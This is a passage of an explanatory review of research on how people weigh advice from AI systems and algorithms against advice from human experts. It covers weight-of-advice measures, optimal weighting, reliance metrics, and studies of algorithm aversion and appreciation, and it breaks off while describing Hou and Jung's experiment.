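# When people trust AI advisers more than human experts, and whether that trust tracks accuracy

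## What does it mean to trust an adviser, and how is it measured?

An adviser is a person or an AI system that gives a recommendation someone else is free to accept or reject. In the past few years, people have begun asking chatbots the same questions they take to doctors, lawyers and financial planners. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. Psychologists were studying how people use advice well before that, first from other people and later from algorithms, and research on AI advice has largely adopted their methods.

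A person who receives advice still makes the decision. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of 120 articles, therefore excludes systems that act on their own or that act unless a human steps in. A navigation app that suggests a route is an adviser, but a self-driving car is not.

### Trust and reliance

In this literature, trust is a person's stated belief that an adviser is competent and well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and researchers measure it by how far the person's final answer moves towards the advice.

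Trust and reliance are close to synonyms in everyday talk, but people can rely fully on an adviser they trust little. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the example of a bank adviser. A customer who suspects that her adviser earns a bonus on whatever he sells would rate her trust in him at two out of seven on a questionnaire. She still opens the account he recommends, because she has looked around and can't find a better one. Someone who thinks highly of an adviser can also turn down a recommendation that looks wrong. Self-confidence and the perceived risk of the decision also affect what people do, whatever they think of the adviser.

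Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI, even though they described it as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up. They thought better of human experts but used them less. The paper attributes this to social barriers to asking an expert, which remain however much students respect the expert, whereas asking a machine is easy. The interviews can't show how common this pattern is, but they suggest that a survey of whom people trust could rank AI and human experts in the opposite order from a record of whom they ask.

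### The judge-adviser experiment

To measure reliance, researchers mostly use the judge-adviser experiment, which runs in three steps:

1. The participant, or "judge", answers a question alone, for instance the distance between two cities.
2. The experimenter shows the judge an adviser's answer, often with a source label that says who or what wrote it. The label may or may not be true.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which can be the same as the first.

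The first step is easy to skip, but the design depends on it. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a judge who ends up agreeing with the adviser was persuaded or already agreed.

For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

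Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved 30 out of a possible 60, so their weight on the advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. When two groups see the same advice, labelled as an algorithm's for one and a person's for the other, a lower weight on the algorithm's advice is called algorithm aversion and a higher weight is called algorithm appreciation.

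The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. If the advice is 102 instead of 160, a final answer of 105 produces a weight of 2.5, and any move away from the advice produces a negative number. In one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops every round with a gap of less than five units and limits the remaining values to between 0 and 1. It also reports how other cut-offs would have changed the result, which is good practice because the choice of cut-off can change an average.

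Averages also hide how much people's responses to advice vary, so a mean weight of 0.4 may describe almost nobody. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites four experiments in which judges kept their own estimate or adopted the advice outright in close to half of all cases, and averaged the two in only about 20%.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 143 studies, 82% of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, students or other lay people receive an anonymous stranger's opinion whether they want it or not, decide within minutes, and stand to win or lose a small payment. Patients, by contrast, usually choose to see a doctor, may have known that doctor for years, and have more at stake than a few dollars. Laboratory measurements of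 the weight people give advice are good evidence of how a label or description changes that weight, but weaker evidence of how much anyone would defer to their own doctor.

### How much weight should advice get?

A weight of 0.4 is neither high nor low until there is something to compare it with. Bednarik and Schultze work out the best weight for a simple case, in which the judge's and the adviser's estimates are both unbiased (right on average) and independent (their errors have nothing to do with each other). Write σ²(J) for the variance of the judge's errors, σ²(A) for the adviser's, and w for the weight on the advice. The final estimate then has an error variance of

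(1 − w)² σ²(J) + w² σ²(A)

and this is smallest when

w = σ²(J) / (σ²(J) + σ²(A))

The best weight to give advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and adviser's error variances. If the two are equally accurate, the judge should average their estimates. If the judge's typical error is 20 and the adviser's is 10, the variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. The combined estimate then has a typical error of about 8.9, lower than either had alone.

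Giving advice the wrong weight makes the final judgment less accurate. A judge in this position who gives the advice a weight of 0.37 ends up with a typical error of about 13.1, compared with 11.2 from plain averaging and 10 from simply adopting the advice.

But people rarely know the two error variances. Bednarik and Schultze also model a judge who misjudges the ratio between them, and find that plain averaging beats weighting when the real difference in ability is small or hard to see. Picking one estimate beats averaging only if its error variance is less than a third of the other's and the judge picks the right one. These comparisons also assume that the judge's and adviser's errors are independent. If the two share a bias, averaging does not cancel it.

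### What people do with advice

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effects from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The average was 32% when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

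We can use the same formula to work out what people would have to believe for these weights to be optimal. A weight of 0.37 is optimal if the adviser's typical error is about 30% larger than one's own, and a weight of 0.48 is optimal if it is very slightly larger. So when the experimenter presents an adviser as an expert, or as the average of many estimates, people treat that adviser as roughly their equal. Psychologists call this habit of overweighting one's own view egocentric discounting.

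The meta-analysis found no effect of age, gender or how individualist a country is, though hardly any samples included children or people over 65. The type of question did matter. When advisers were described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with one objective answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones.

The data from Bailey and colleagues support the conclusion that an adviser's description affects how much advice people take, but nobody has yet shown how much accuracy adds once the description is fixed. Their most quoted conclusion goes further, saying that the perceived quality of the adviser, and not the actual accuracy of the advice, uniquely predicts advice-taking. They could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the effects, so they left it out of the model that tests the predictors against each other. Tested alone, accuracy did predict advice-taking.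 The claim that low and neutral descriptions have the same effect is also shaky, since the combined model does find a difference between them (p = 0.037).

Studies with small effects also appear to have gone unpublished. Correcting for that lowers the three weights to about 29%, 36% and 41%. The literature search dates from February 2020, before chatbots, so most of these advisers were human.

### When answers are right or wrong

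Many decisions are choices between distinct options, such as whether a review is fake or genuine, or whether a patient needs an ambulance, so researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice. They can instead measure how often people switch to the advice after disagreeing with it (the switch fraction), or how often their final answers agree with it (the agreement fraction). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for both. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right.

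Schemmer and colleagues do take account of it. They set aside the cases where the AI merely confirms the judge's first answer, which leaves four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Holding firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

*Relative AI reliance* measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when their initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often they kept their initial answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

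Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Ten used the two measures above, and another ten used an older scheme based only on the advice and the final answer. Under the older scheme, a person who was wrong to begin with, got wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as overreliant, even though the AI may not have affected their answer.

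In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to its answer in 29.6% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 71.9% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could pick out wrong advice.

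When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong (they kept their own answer in the other 71.9%). They were reluctant to switch and could barely tell when they should. In a task with two options, someone who can't tell good advice from bad will switch to right advice and reject wrong advice at rates that add up to about 100%, however often they switch. Only the excess over 100% is evidence of skill, and here the rates add up to 101.5%.

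A second group saw the AI's verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted. They switched to the AI's answer in 38.9% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own in 69.5% of the cases where that was right. The two rates add up to about eight points more than 100%, which indicates some skill in deciding when to follow the AI, though the rise in correct switching only just reached statistical significance.

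Reporting one rate without the other can therefore make almost any design look good. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to more correct switching than explanations that listed the AI's reasons feature by feature, but people held firm less often with examples than with no explanation. Combining the two rates can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better judgement.

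### What a trust rating captures

Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it directly, using rating scales. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale for people who get medical advice from an AI. The scale has five trust items, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five distrust items, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". The items cover beliefs and feelings about the advice the person has just read, whereas older scales measure trust in a system or in technology in general.

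To test the scale, the researchers gave 385 people in the UK a description of someone's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting it out. They then read advice from an LLM, chose again and filled in the scale. The LLM's advice differed from the first choice of 146 participants, so they had the chance to switch.

Among those 146, trust correlated with switching at 0.35, so the rating accounts for about 12% of the variation in what people did. Distrust correlated with switching at −0.19. The correlation was 0.24 for the most widely used general scale, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, and 0.07 for a measure of people's general readiness to trust technology. Kopka and colleagues conclude that a scale written for the situation predicts behaviour better than a general one. They may well be right, but the margins of error overlap a good deal (0.20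 to 0.49 for the trust rating, 0.09 to 0.39 for the Trust in Automated Systems Survey). People also filled in the scale after deciding, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed the advice.

Other studies report similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between trust ratings and agreement with AI advice, which means that trust ratings accounted for 18% of the variation in agreement. Low trust can mean more work instead of less reliance, as one participant explained: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a chatbot and found that only trust in its competence predicted whether people followed its advice, and that the link was modest. Believing that a chatbot means well may therefore raise a person's trust score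 without changing their decisions.

People's behaviour can also change while their trust ratings stay almost the same. In the hotel-review experiment, the highlighted words changed how often people switched, but average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them. Even a well-built rating doesn't measure whether the advice deserved trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, likewise argues that a high or low score can't establish good judgement, and that what matters is whether trust changes with evidence about how the system performs.

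### Four ways for trust to track accuracy

"Does trust follow accuracy?" is really several questions, and the answer to one says little about the others.

Trust can track accuracy across tasks if people favour an AI for the jobs it does well and a person for the rest. *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants preferred a human adviser for naming the emotion on a face and an AI for sums. Whether that preference is well founded depends on how good AI is at reading faces. The review notes that this is changing, so a preference that was once sensible can become outdated.

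Trust can also track accuracy across populations and years. If it does, people would trust AI advisers more in countries where the systems perform better, and trust would rise as the systems improve. Almost all the evidence on this comes from surveys, so it can show whether trust ratings track accuracy, but not whether people's reliance on the advice does.

When advisers have different records, trust tracks accuracy if people give more weight to the adviser who has been right more often. At least for numerical estimates, the best-weight formula shows how much weight the advice should get. If the adviser's typical error falls to half a person's own, the best weight is 0.8. Someone who responds by raising the weight from 0.37 to 0.48 has moved in the right direction but is still far below that.

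Calibration is the match between how much people trust an adviser overall and how often it is right. It is hard to check with trust ratings, because nobody knows what accuracy a score of five out of seven corresponds to. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing people's confidence in an LLM's answers with how often those answers are correct.

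For trust to track accuracy from one answer to the next, a person needs discrimination, the ability to accept an adviser's right answers and reject its wrong ones. If a chatbot is right three times out of four, a user who believes every answer has a 75% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to reject. That user does best by always following the chatbot if it is right more often than they are, and never following it if it isn't. Doing better requires errors with a pattern that a person can spot, and Schemmer and colleagues point out that random errors have none.

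With only moderate discrimination between right and wrong answers, avoiding most of the wrong ones means rejecting many of the right ones too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a case where an LLM gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds the answers it is least confident in. Its confidence is well calibrated, and given one right and one wrong answer, it ranks the right one higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reducing the error rate to 5% still requires discarding 52% of the correct answers. A person who could tell right answers from wrong ones no better than this would face much the same trade-off.

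## Why do people sometimes reject a more accurate algorithm?

The case for treating rejection as a mistake begins with a 1954 comparison by the American psychologist Paul Meehl of two ways to make a prediction about someone from the same facts. In clinical prediction, an expert looks over test scores, interview notes and life history and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines those facts the same way every time. Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on outcomes such as academic success and parole violations, and the formulas did better. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the expert. A meta-analysis in 2000 put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

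Many professionals continued to work without formulas. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used formulas for clinical predictions.

Rejecting an algorithm's advice can be sensible, because an expert may have information that the algorithm lacks. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced error, but their small ones didn't help. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, therefore call aversion an apparent mistake only where the algorithm is known to do better. Some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, as *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes,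 while others use it for any general disapproval of algorithms.

### Betting against the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which rejecting the algorithm would cost people money. The 2,367 participants made forecasts from real data, and a statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. In three experiments, participants played admissions officers and predicted how business school students had done relative to their classmates, using application details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. In the other two, they predicted where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports.

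In four of the studies, the researchers varied what people saw before choosing whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Some saw how the human's forecasts compared with the right answers, some saw how the model's did, some saw both, and some saw neither. The human was usually the participant, but in Study 4 it was somebody else. When the forecasts were about students, the choice covered ten forecasts and usually paid $1 for each one within five percentiles of the truth. When they were about states, it covered a single forecast, which paid $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

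Most people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts bet on the model, but across the studies, most of those who had seen them bet on the human.

| Study | Forecasts about | Rival to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in bets on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | Oneself | 23.1 | 26.7 | About 40 points |
| 2 | Students | Oneself | 22.6 | 29.1 | No comparison group |
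| 3a | States | Oneself | 4.3 | 8.5 | About 13 points |
| 3b | States | Oneself | 4.4 | 8.3 | About 15 points |
| 4 | Students | Another participant | 23.1 | 26.7 | About 23 points |

The errors are in percentiles for students and ranks for states, and come from the practice rounds of people who saw both forecasters. The last column compares those people with participants who never saw the model perform. Its percentage-point gaps are approximations calculated from the paper's significance tests.

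Of the people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even this group was less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it forecast. The gap was about 33 percentage points in Study 1, but in Study 3a it was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.111). In Study 1, the average participant earned $1.38 from their own forecasts and would have earned $1.78 from the model's.

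The fall was smallest in the airline studies, where the model made about half as much error as the human. That could mean people take relative accuracy into account. But the airline participants were also online workers rather than laboratory volunteers, and they bet on one forecast instead of ten, so the comparison doesn't show whether accuracy was the reason.

### Harsher judgement of machine errors

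Dietvorst and colleagues explain the result by saying that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In Study 1, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had seen the model's forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts fell only from 2.70 to 2.47 after they saw their errors, a difference that could be chance. Seeing human errors clearly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where participants judged another person's forecasts instead of their own.

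People sometimes reject a more accurate algorithm partly because it disappoints them. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get about 17 right. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's results lowered their estimate for it to about 15, and people who had seen their own results lowered theirs to about 8. Both estimates roughly halved, so on this measure people learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's. The estimate for the model dropped by more states because people had expected more of it to begin with. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes the same pattern in financial advice, where users who expect perfection take any error as proof that the system is fundamentally inadequate.

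But disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because people in Study 3b who had seen both forecasters' results also misjudged the model. They estimated its average error at 6.5 ranks, when it was really 4.4, but estimated their own almost perfectly, at 8.3. People who had seen no results guessed 5.1 for the model, which was closer.

Even so, on average they thought the model was the better forecaster. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

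### Wanting some control

In the 2015 experiments, people had to either hand over the whole decision or ignore the model, which is closer to delegating than to taking advice. In their 2016 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues let some people adjust the model's forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32% of people who couldn't change its forecasts and 76% of those who could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

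People were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. Among 816 online participants, 47% accepted a model they couldn't change. The share was 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. The earlier draft reports a similar result for the airline task, where the share rose from 47% to 75%. In that draft, the preference also persisted after feedback. After a first round in which people could adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unaltered in the next round, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust its forecasts in the first.

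Another group in the maths-test experiment saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it however they liked. Their answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. That is roughly equivalent to a weight of advice of 0.56, but the comparison is loose because this group saw the model's forecast before forming their own view, which probably drew them towards it. Still, they took more than half of the model's advice, although most people drawn from the same pool had refused to let it decide. Some of the apparent rejection in the 2015 results is probably due to the all-or-nothing choice.

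People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

### "My case is different"

In medicine, patients may resist an algorithm because they think it will treat them as average cases and miss what is particular about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this concern uniqueness neglect. They found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human provider, and would pay less for it.

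Longoni and colleagues found that the resistance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. The conditions that removed the resistance are the best evidence for their explanation. Someone who only thought the AI was bad at medicine should have objected to it for other patients too.

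The ratings that Dietvorst and colleagues collected in 2015 fit this account. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but they did not think so when the cases were states.

In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) disputed Longoni and colleagues' claim that people resisted medical AI even when it clearly outperformed human providers. They re-examined three of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, in which participants compared a human provider with an alternative on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the alternative. When the alternative was an AI with a better record, average scores ran from 4.64 to 5.97, so on average participants preferred the AI, though less strongly than they preferred an equally superior human.

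Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they never meant that people always reject medical AI. They see being an AI as a drawback that better accuracy or a lower price can outweigh. In one of their experiments, people chose among providers that varied in type, accuracy and cost, and whether the provider was human or AI mattered slightly more than accuracy. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range would have given it more chance to matter. The average penalty for being an AI was about 30 points of utility (the score the analysis gives each feature), but people varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 52. If those scores follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the AI, other things equal.

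Both sides therefore agree that patients will choose an AI if it is sufficiently better. Pezzo and Beckstead worry that later writers will cite such experiments as though accuracy made no difference.

### Tasks that seem to need a person

People also trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, meaning tasks that depend on taste or feeling, than for tasks that seemed objective, according to Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019). *Task-dependent algorithm aversion* reports their four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. When the researchers made the same task seem more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it. Making the algorithm seem more capable of human-like emotion also increased its use for subjective tasks.

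Earlier studies also found a preference for human advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites studies in which people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes. It also cites one in which people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation when it came from a doctor than from a computer.

Castelo and colleagues regard the belief that algorithms can't do subjective tasks as mistaken. Their experiments show that changing this belief changes what people do, but whether the belief is mistaken depends on the task and the system. A friend of ten years has information about a person's sense of humour that a recommender system may lack, so asking the friend about a joke isn't obviously an error. And if there is no agreed right answer, it is hard to say which adviser was more accurate.

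### A chance of being exactly right

Some people accept that an algorithm is better on average and still reject it, because they want something other than the smallest average error. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between errors of 0 and 2 feels larger than the difference between errors of 10 and 12.

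Suppose one forecaster is always off by 10. Another is exactly right half the time and off by 24 the other half, so its average error is 12. The expected penalty for each is

expected penalty = Σ p(e) × P(e)

where p(e) is the probability of an error of size e and P(e) is how bad that error feels. If the penalty equals the size of the error, the steady forecaster wins, 10 to 12. If it grows with the square root of the error, the steady forecaster gets a penalty of about 3.2 and the erratic one about 2.4, so the erratic one looks better despite being less accurate on average.

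Dietvorst and Bharti found this preference for variable performance in nine studies with 4,820 participants. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes their main test. Participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often when the task was inherently less predictable. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm performed better on average, because they thought their own forecast was more likely to be perfect.

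Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, extends the idea with 16 more studies. People tend to predict the single most likely outcome, while a standard statistical model predicts the average to avoid large errors. The model may therefore give people a kind of forecast they don't want.

This is hard to apply to the 2015 experiments, though, because participants there thought the model was more likely than they were to produce a perfect forecast, and many rejected it anyway. Among people in Study 3b who believed this, seeing the model err still reduced bets on it from 63% to 55%. A later study described by Chicago Booth suggests one explanation. People who heard that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasting, even when they believed the algorithm would beat them. They treated their own judgement as the default and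 asked whether the machine was good enough to replace it, when they should have asked which was better.

### Overconfidence, or a liking for people?

In most of these forecasting experiments, participants choose between the algorithm's forecasts and their own, so the results may reflect people's confidence in themselves more than their view of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence of this in Study 2 of the 2015 paper, where some participants were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual five. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for everyone else) but no more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often. People were also more willing to bet on the model against another participant in Study 4 than against themselves in Study 1.

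Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because seeing the model err also reduced bets on it in Study 4, where participants couldn't choose their own forecasts. In an experiment described in *Blame the Machine?*, 130 business students discounted the same stock-price forecast much more steeply when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought a person had made it.

In that kind of comparison, a lower rating for the machine's version could come from dislike of the machine or from extra credit for the person. Morewedge (2022) argues for the second explanation in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*. Separating the two requires a version with no source label, which Zhang and Gosline (2023) included in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*. They asked people to rate advertising and campaign material by professional writers and by ChatGPT. Without labels, people rated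 the AI's work higher. Learning that a human expert had written something raised its rating, while learning that AI was involved made no difference.

This is good evidence that people favour humans when judging writing, but weaker evidence about advice, where a bad answer can leave the reader worse off. The 2015 results also don't fit a general preference for humans, because most participants backed the model until they saw it make mistakes. Favouritism better explains how people choose between advisers that seem equally good than why they lose confidence in a model after an error.

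That loss of confidence isn't universal. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b partly because similar experiments before Study 3a had given weaker results. Logg and colleagues mention older work in which some people still preferred a computer's argument after seeing it err. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* summarises the recent research and lists studies that found aversion and others that found the reverse. Seeing a machine fail can put people off it, but the size of the effect varies too much to treat as a fixed feature of human psychology.

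### Which reasons should weaken as AI improves?

Visible mistakes should matter less as they become rarer, and Dietvorst and colleagues expected that people would keep using an algorithm they had seen err if it was superior enough. But expectations can rise with performance, and a user who has come to expect perfection may react badly to one conspicuous error in a hundred answers.

The worry about being treated as an average case should also fade where systems take account of the individual. In Longoni and colleagues' experiment, describing care as personalised removed the resistance. People have more reason to believe that advice is personalised when a chatbot asks follow-up questions than when it is only labelled that way. Beliefs about subjective tasks will probably change more slowly, because someone who thinks a machine can't give good advice about a marriage may never see a result that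 proves otherwise.

Better AI can't satisfy people's wish to be exactly right when the outcome itself is unpredictable. In Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, the algorithm was already as good as any forecaster could be, but people still became less willing to use it as uncertainty grew. The same could happen with investments or long-range medical forecasts. Dietvorst suggested that people may be more patient with systems that learn, because they can imagine such a system becoming near-perfect, but he hadn't tested this.

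The desire for control doesn't depend on accuracy, although a chatbot that only gives advice already satisfies it. A preference for human sources could also persist however good the machines become, though Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that a large enough advantage can overcome it. Overconfidence doesn't depend on the AI's quality either, but it does more harm as the AI improves, because people who keep trusting their own answers miss out on a larger gain each time.

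## When do people take an algorithm's advice over a person's?

Logg and colleagues studied people who hadn't yet seen an algorithm make mistakes and knew little about an adviser except whether it was a person or an algorithm. People make many real decisions in that position. A forecast about the climate or a pension fund can take decades to check, and an employer who hires one candidate never learns how the others would have done.

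### One number, two labels

Logg and colleagues ran judge-adviser experiments in which everyone got the same advice, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the first three experiments both labels were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm. Any difference in how much weight the two groups gave the advice therefore had to come from what they inferred about its source.

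One group guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, and he weighed 164. Another group predicted where ten songs would rank on that week's Billboard Hot 100. A third read a profile of a man or woman and predicted how that person would rate a possible date for looks, humour and company.

| Task | People weighed | Human label | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
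| Guess a man's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a man's weight (students) | 102 | Another participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised its influence by 12 to 16 percentage points. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, advisers whose descriptions suggested high quality had 16 points more influence than those whose descriptions suggested low quality. The comparison is loose, but the two effects seem to be about the same size.

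Age made no difference in the first experiment. People who were more comfortable with numbers gave slightly more weight to the algorithm's advice, but not to the human advisers' advice.

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgement, to predict the result of the dating experiment, and offered them a better chance at $100 for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 14 points more weight, but participants gave the algorithm's advice about 11 points more.

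The participants were predicting which songs and dates other people would like, and a forecast of a song's chart position can be right or wrong. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict Castelo and colleagues' finding that people avoid algorithms for subjective tasks, because someone can believe that an algorithm forecasts hits well and still ask a friend what to listen to.

### More weight, but not enough

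In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained where the advice came from. One group's adviser was a single person picked at random from 314 earlier participants. The other group's was an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. The best-weight formula gives a benchmark for each. An adviser as accurate as oneself deserves 0.5. If 314 such people make independent and unbiased errors, the variance of their average is 1/314 of one person's, so the best weight is

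w = σ² / (σ² + σ²/314) = 314/315

which is almost 1. Participants gave the single person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. They favoured the algorithm, yet they fell short of the best weight by 0.66 for the algorithm and only 0.26 for the person.

Algorithm appreciation is therefore compatible with using the algorithm far too little.

### Two limits on the effect

People's preference for an algorithm's estimate is weaker when the alternative is their own estimate rather than someone else's. Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task from the 2015 experiments and asked 403 people to choose which estimate should determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of those choosing between it and another participant, but by only 66% of those choosing between it and themselves. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 on the same scale), but people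 were more confident in themselves (2.86) than in a stranger (2.53). Confidence in themselves therefore explains the drop better than distrust of the algorithm does.

Professional forecasters did not prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 professional forecasters who worked in US national security. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The advice on the events came from a public forecasting tournament. The online workers gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from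 either source.

Logg and colleagues conclude that this cost the professionals accuracy. With human advice the two groups forecast about equally well, but with algorithmic advice the online workers did better. The measure was the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

Brier score = 2 × (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0 and the worst possible score is 2.

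The evidence that the professionals were reluctant to take the advice is stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate, because the accuracy result depends on only three events. The advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of meeting its target (it missed, for an error score of 0.08), Britain's move a 54% chance (it happened, 0.42) and the sanctions a 12% chance (they happened, 1.55). The average score is 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 anyone would get by answering 50% every time. With three other questions, ignoring the advice might have reduced accuracy more, or not at all. The groups also differed in sex and age as well as expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and they were older on average.

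### Which human?

The human advisers in these experiments were other participants, or forecasters from a tournament. Hou and Jung (2021) argue in *Who is the Expert?* that the choice of human adviser matters a great deal. They listed how earlier studies had described the human and the machine, and found that studies reporting aversion to algorithms mostly used a doctor, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", while those reporting appreciation mostly used other participants.

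The researchers then produced both results with the same questions. Participants estimated, for example, how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another, or how much purple was in a mixed colour. The advice was always the participant's own answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, whatever its label.

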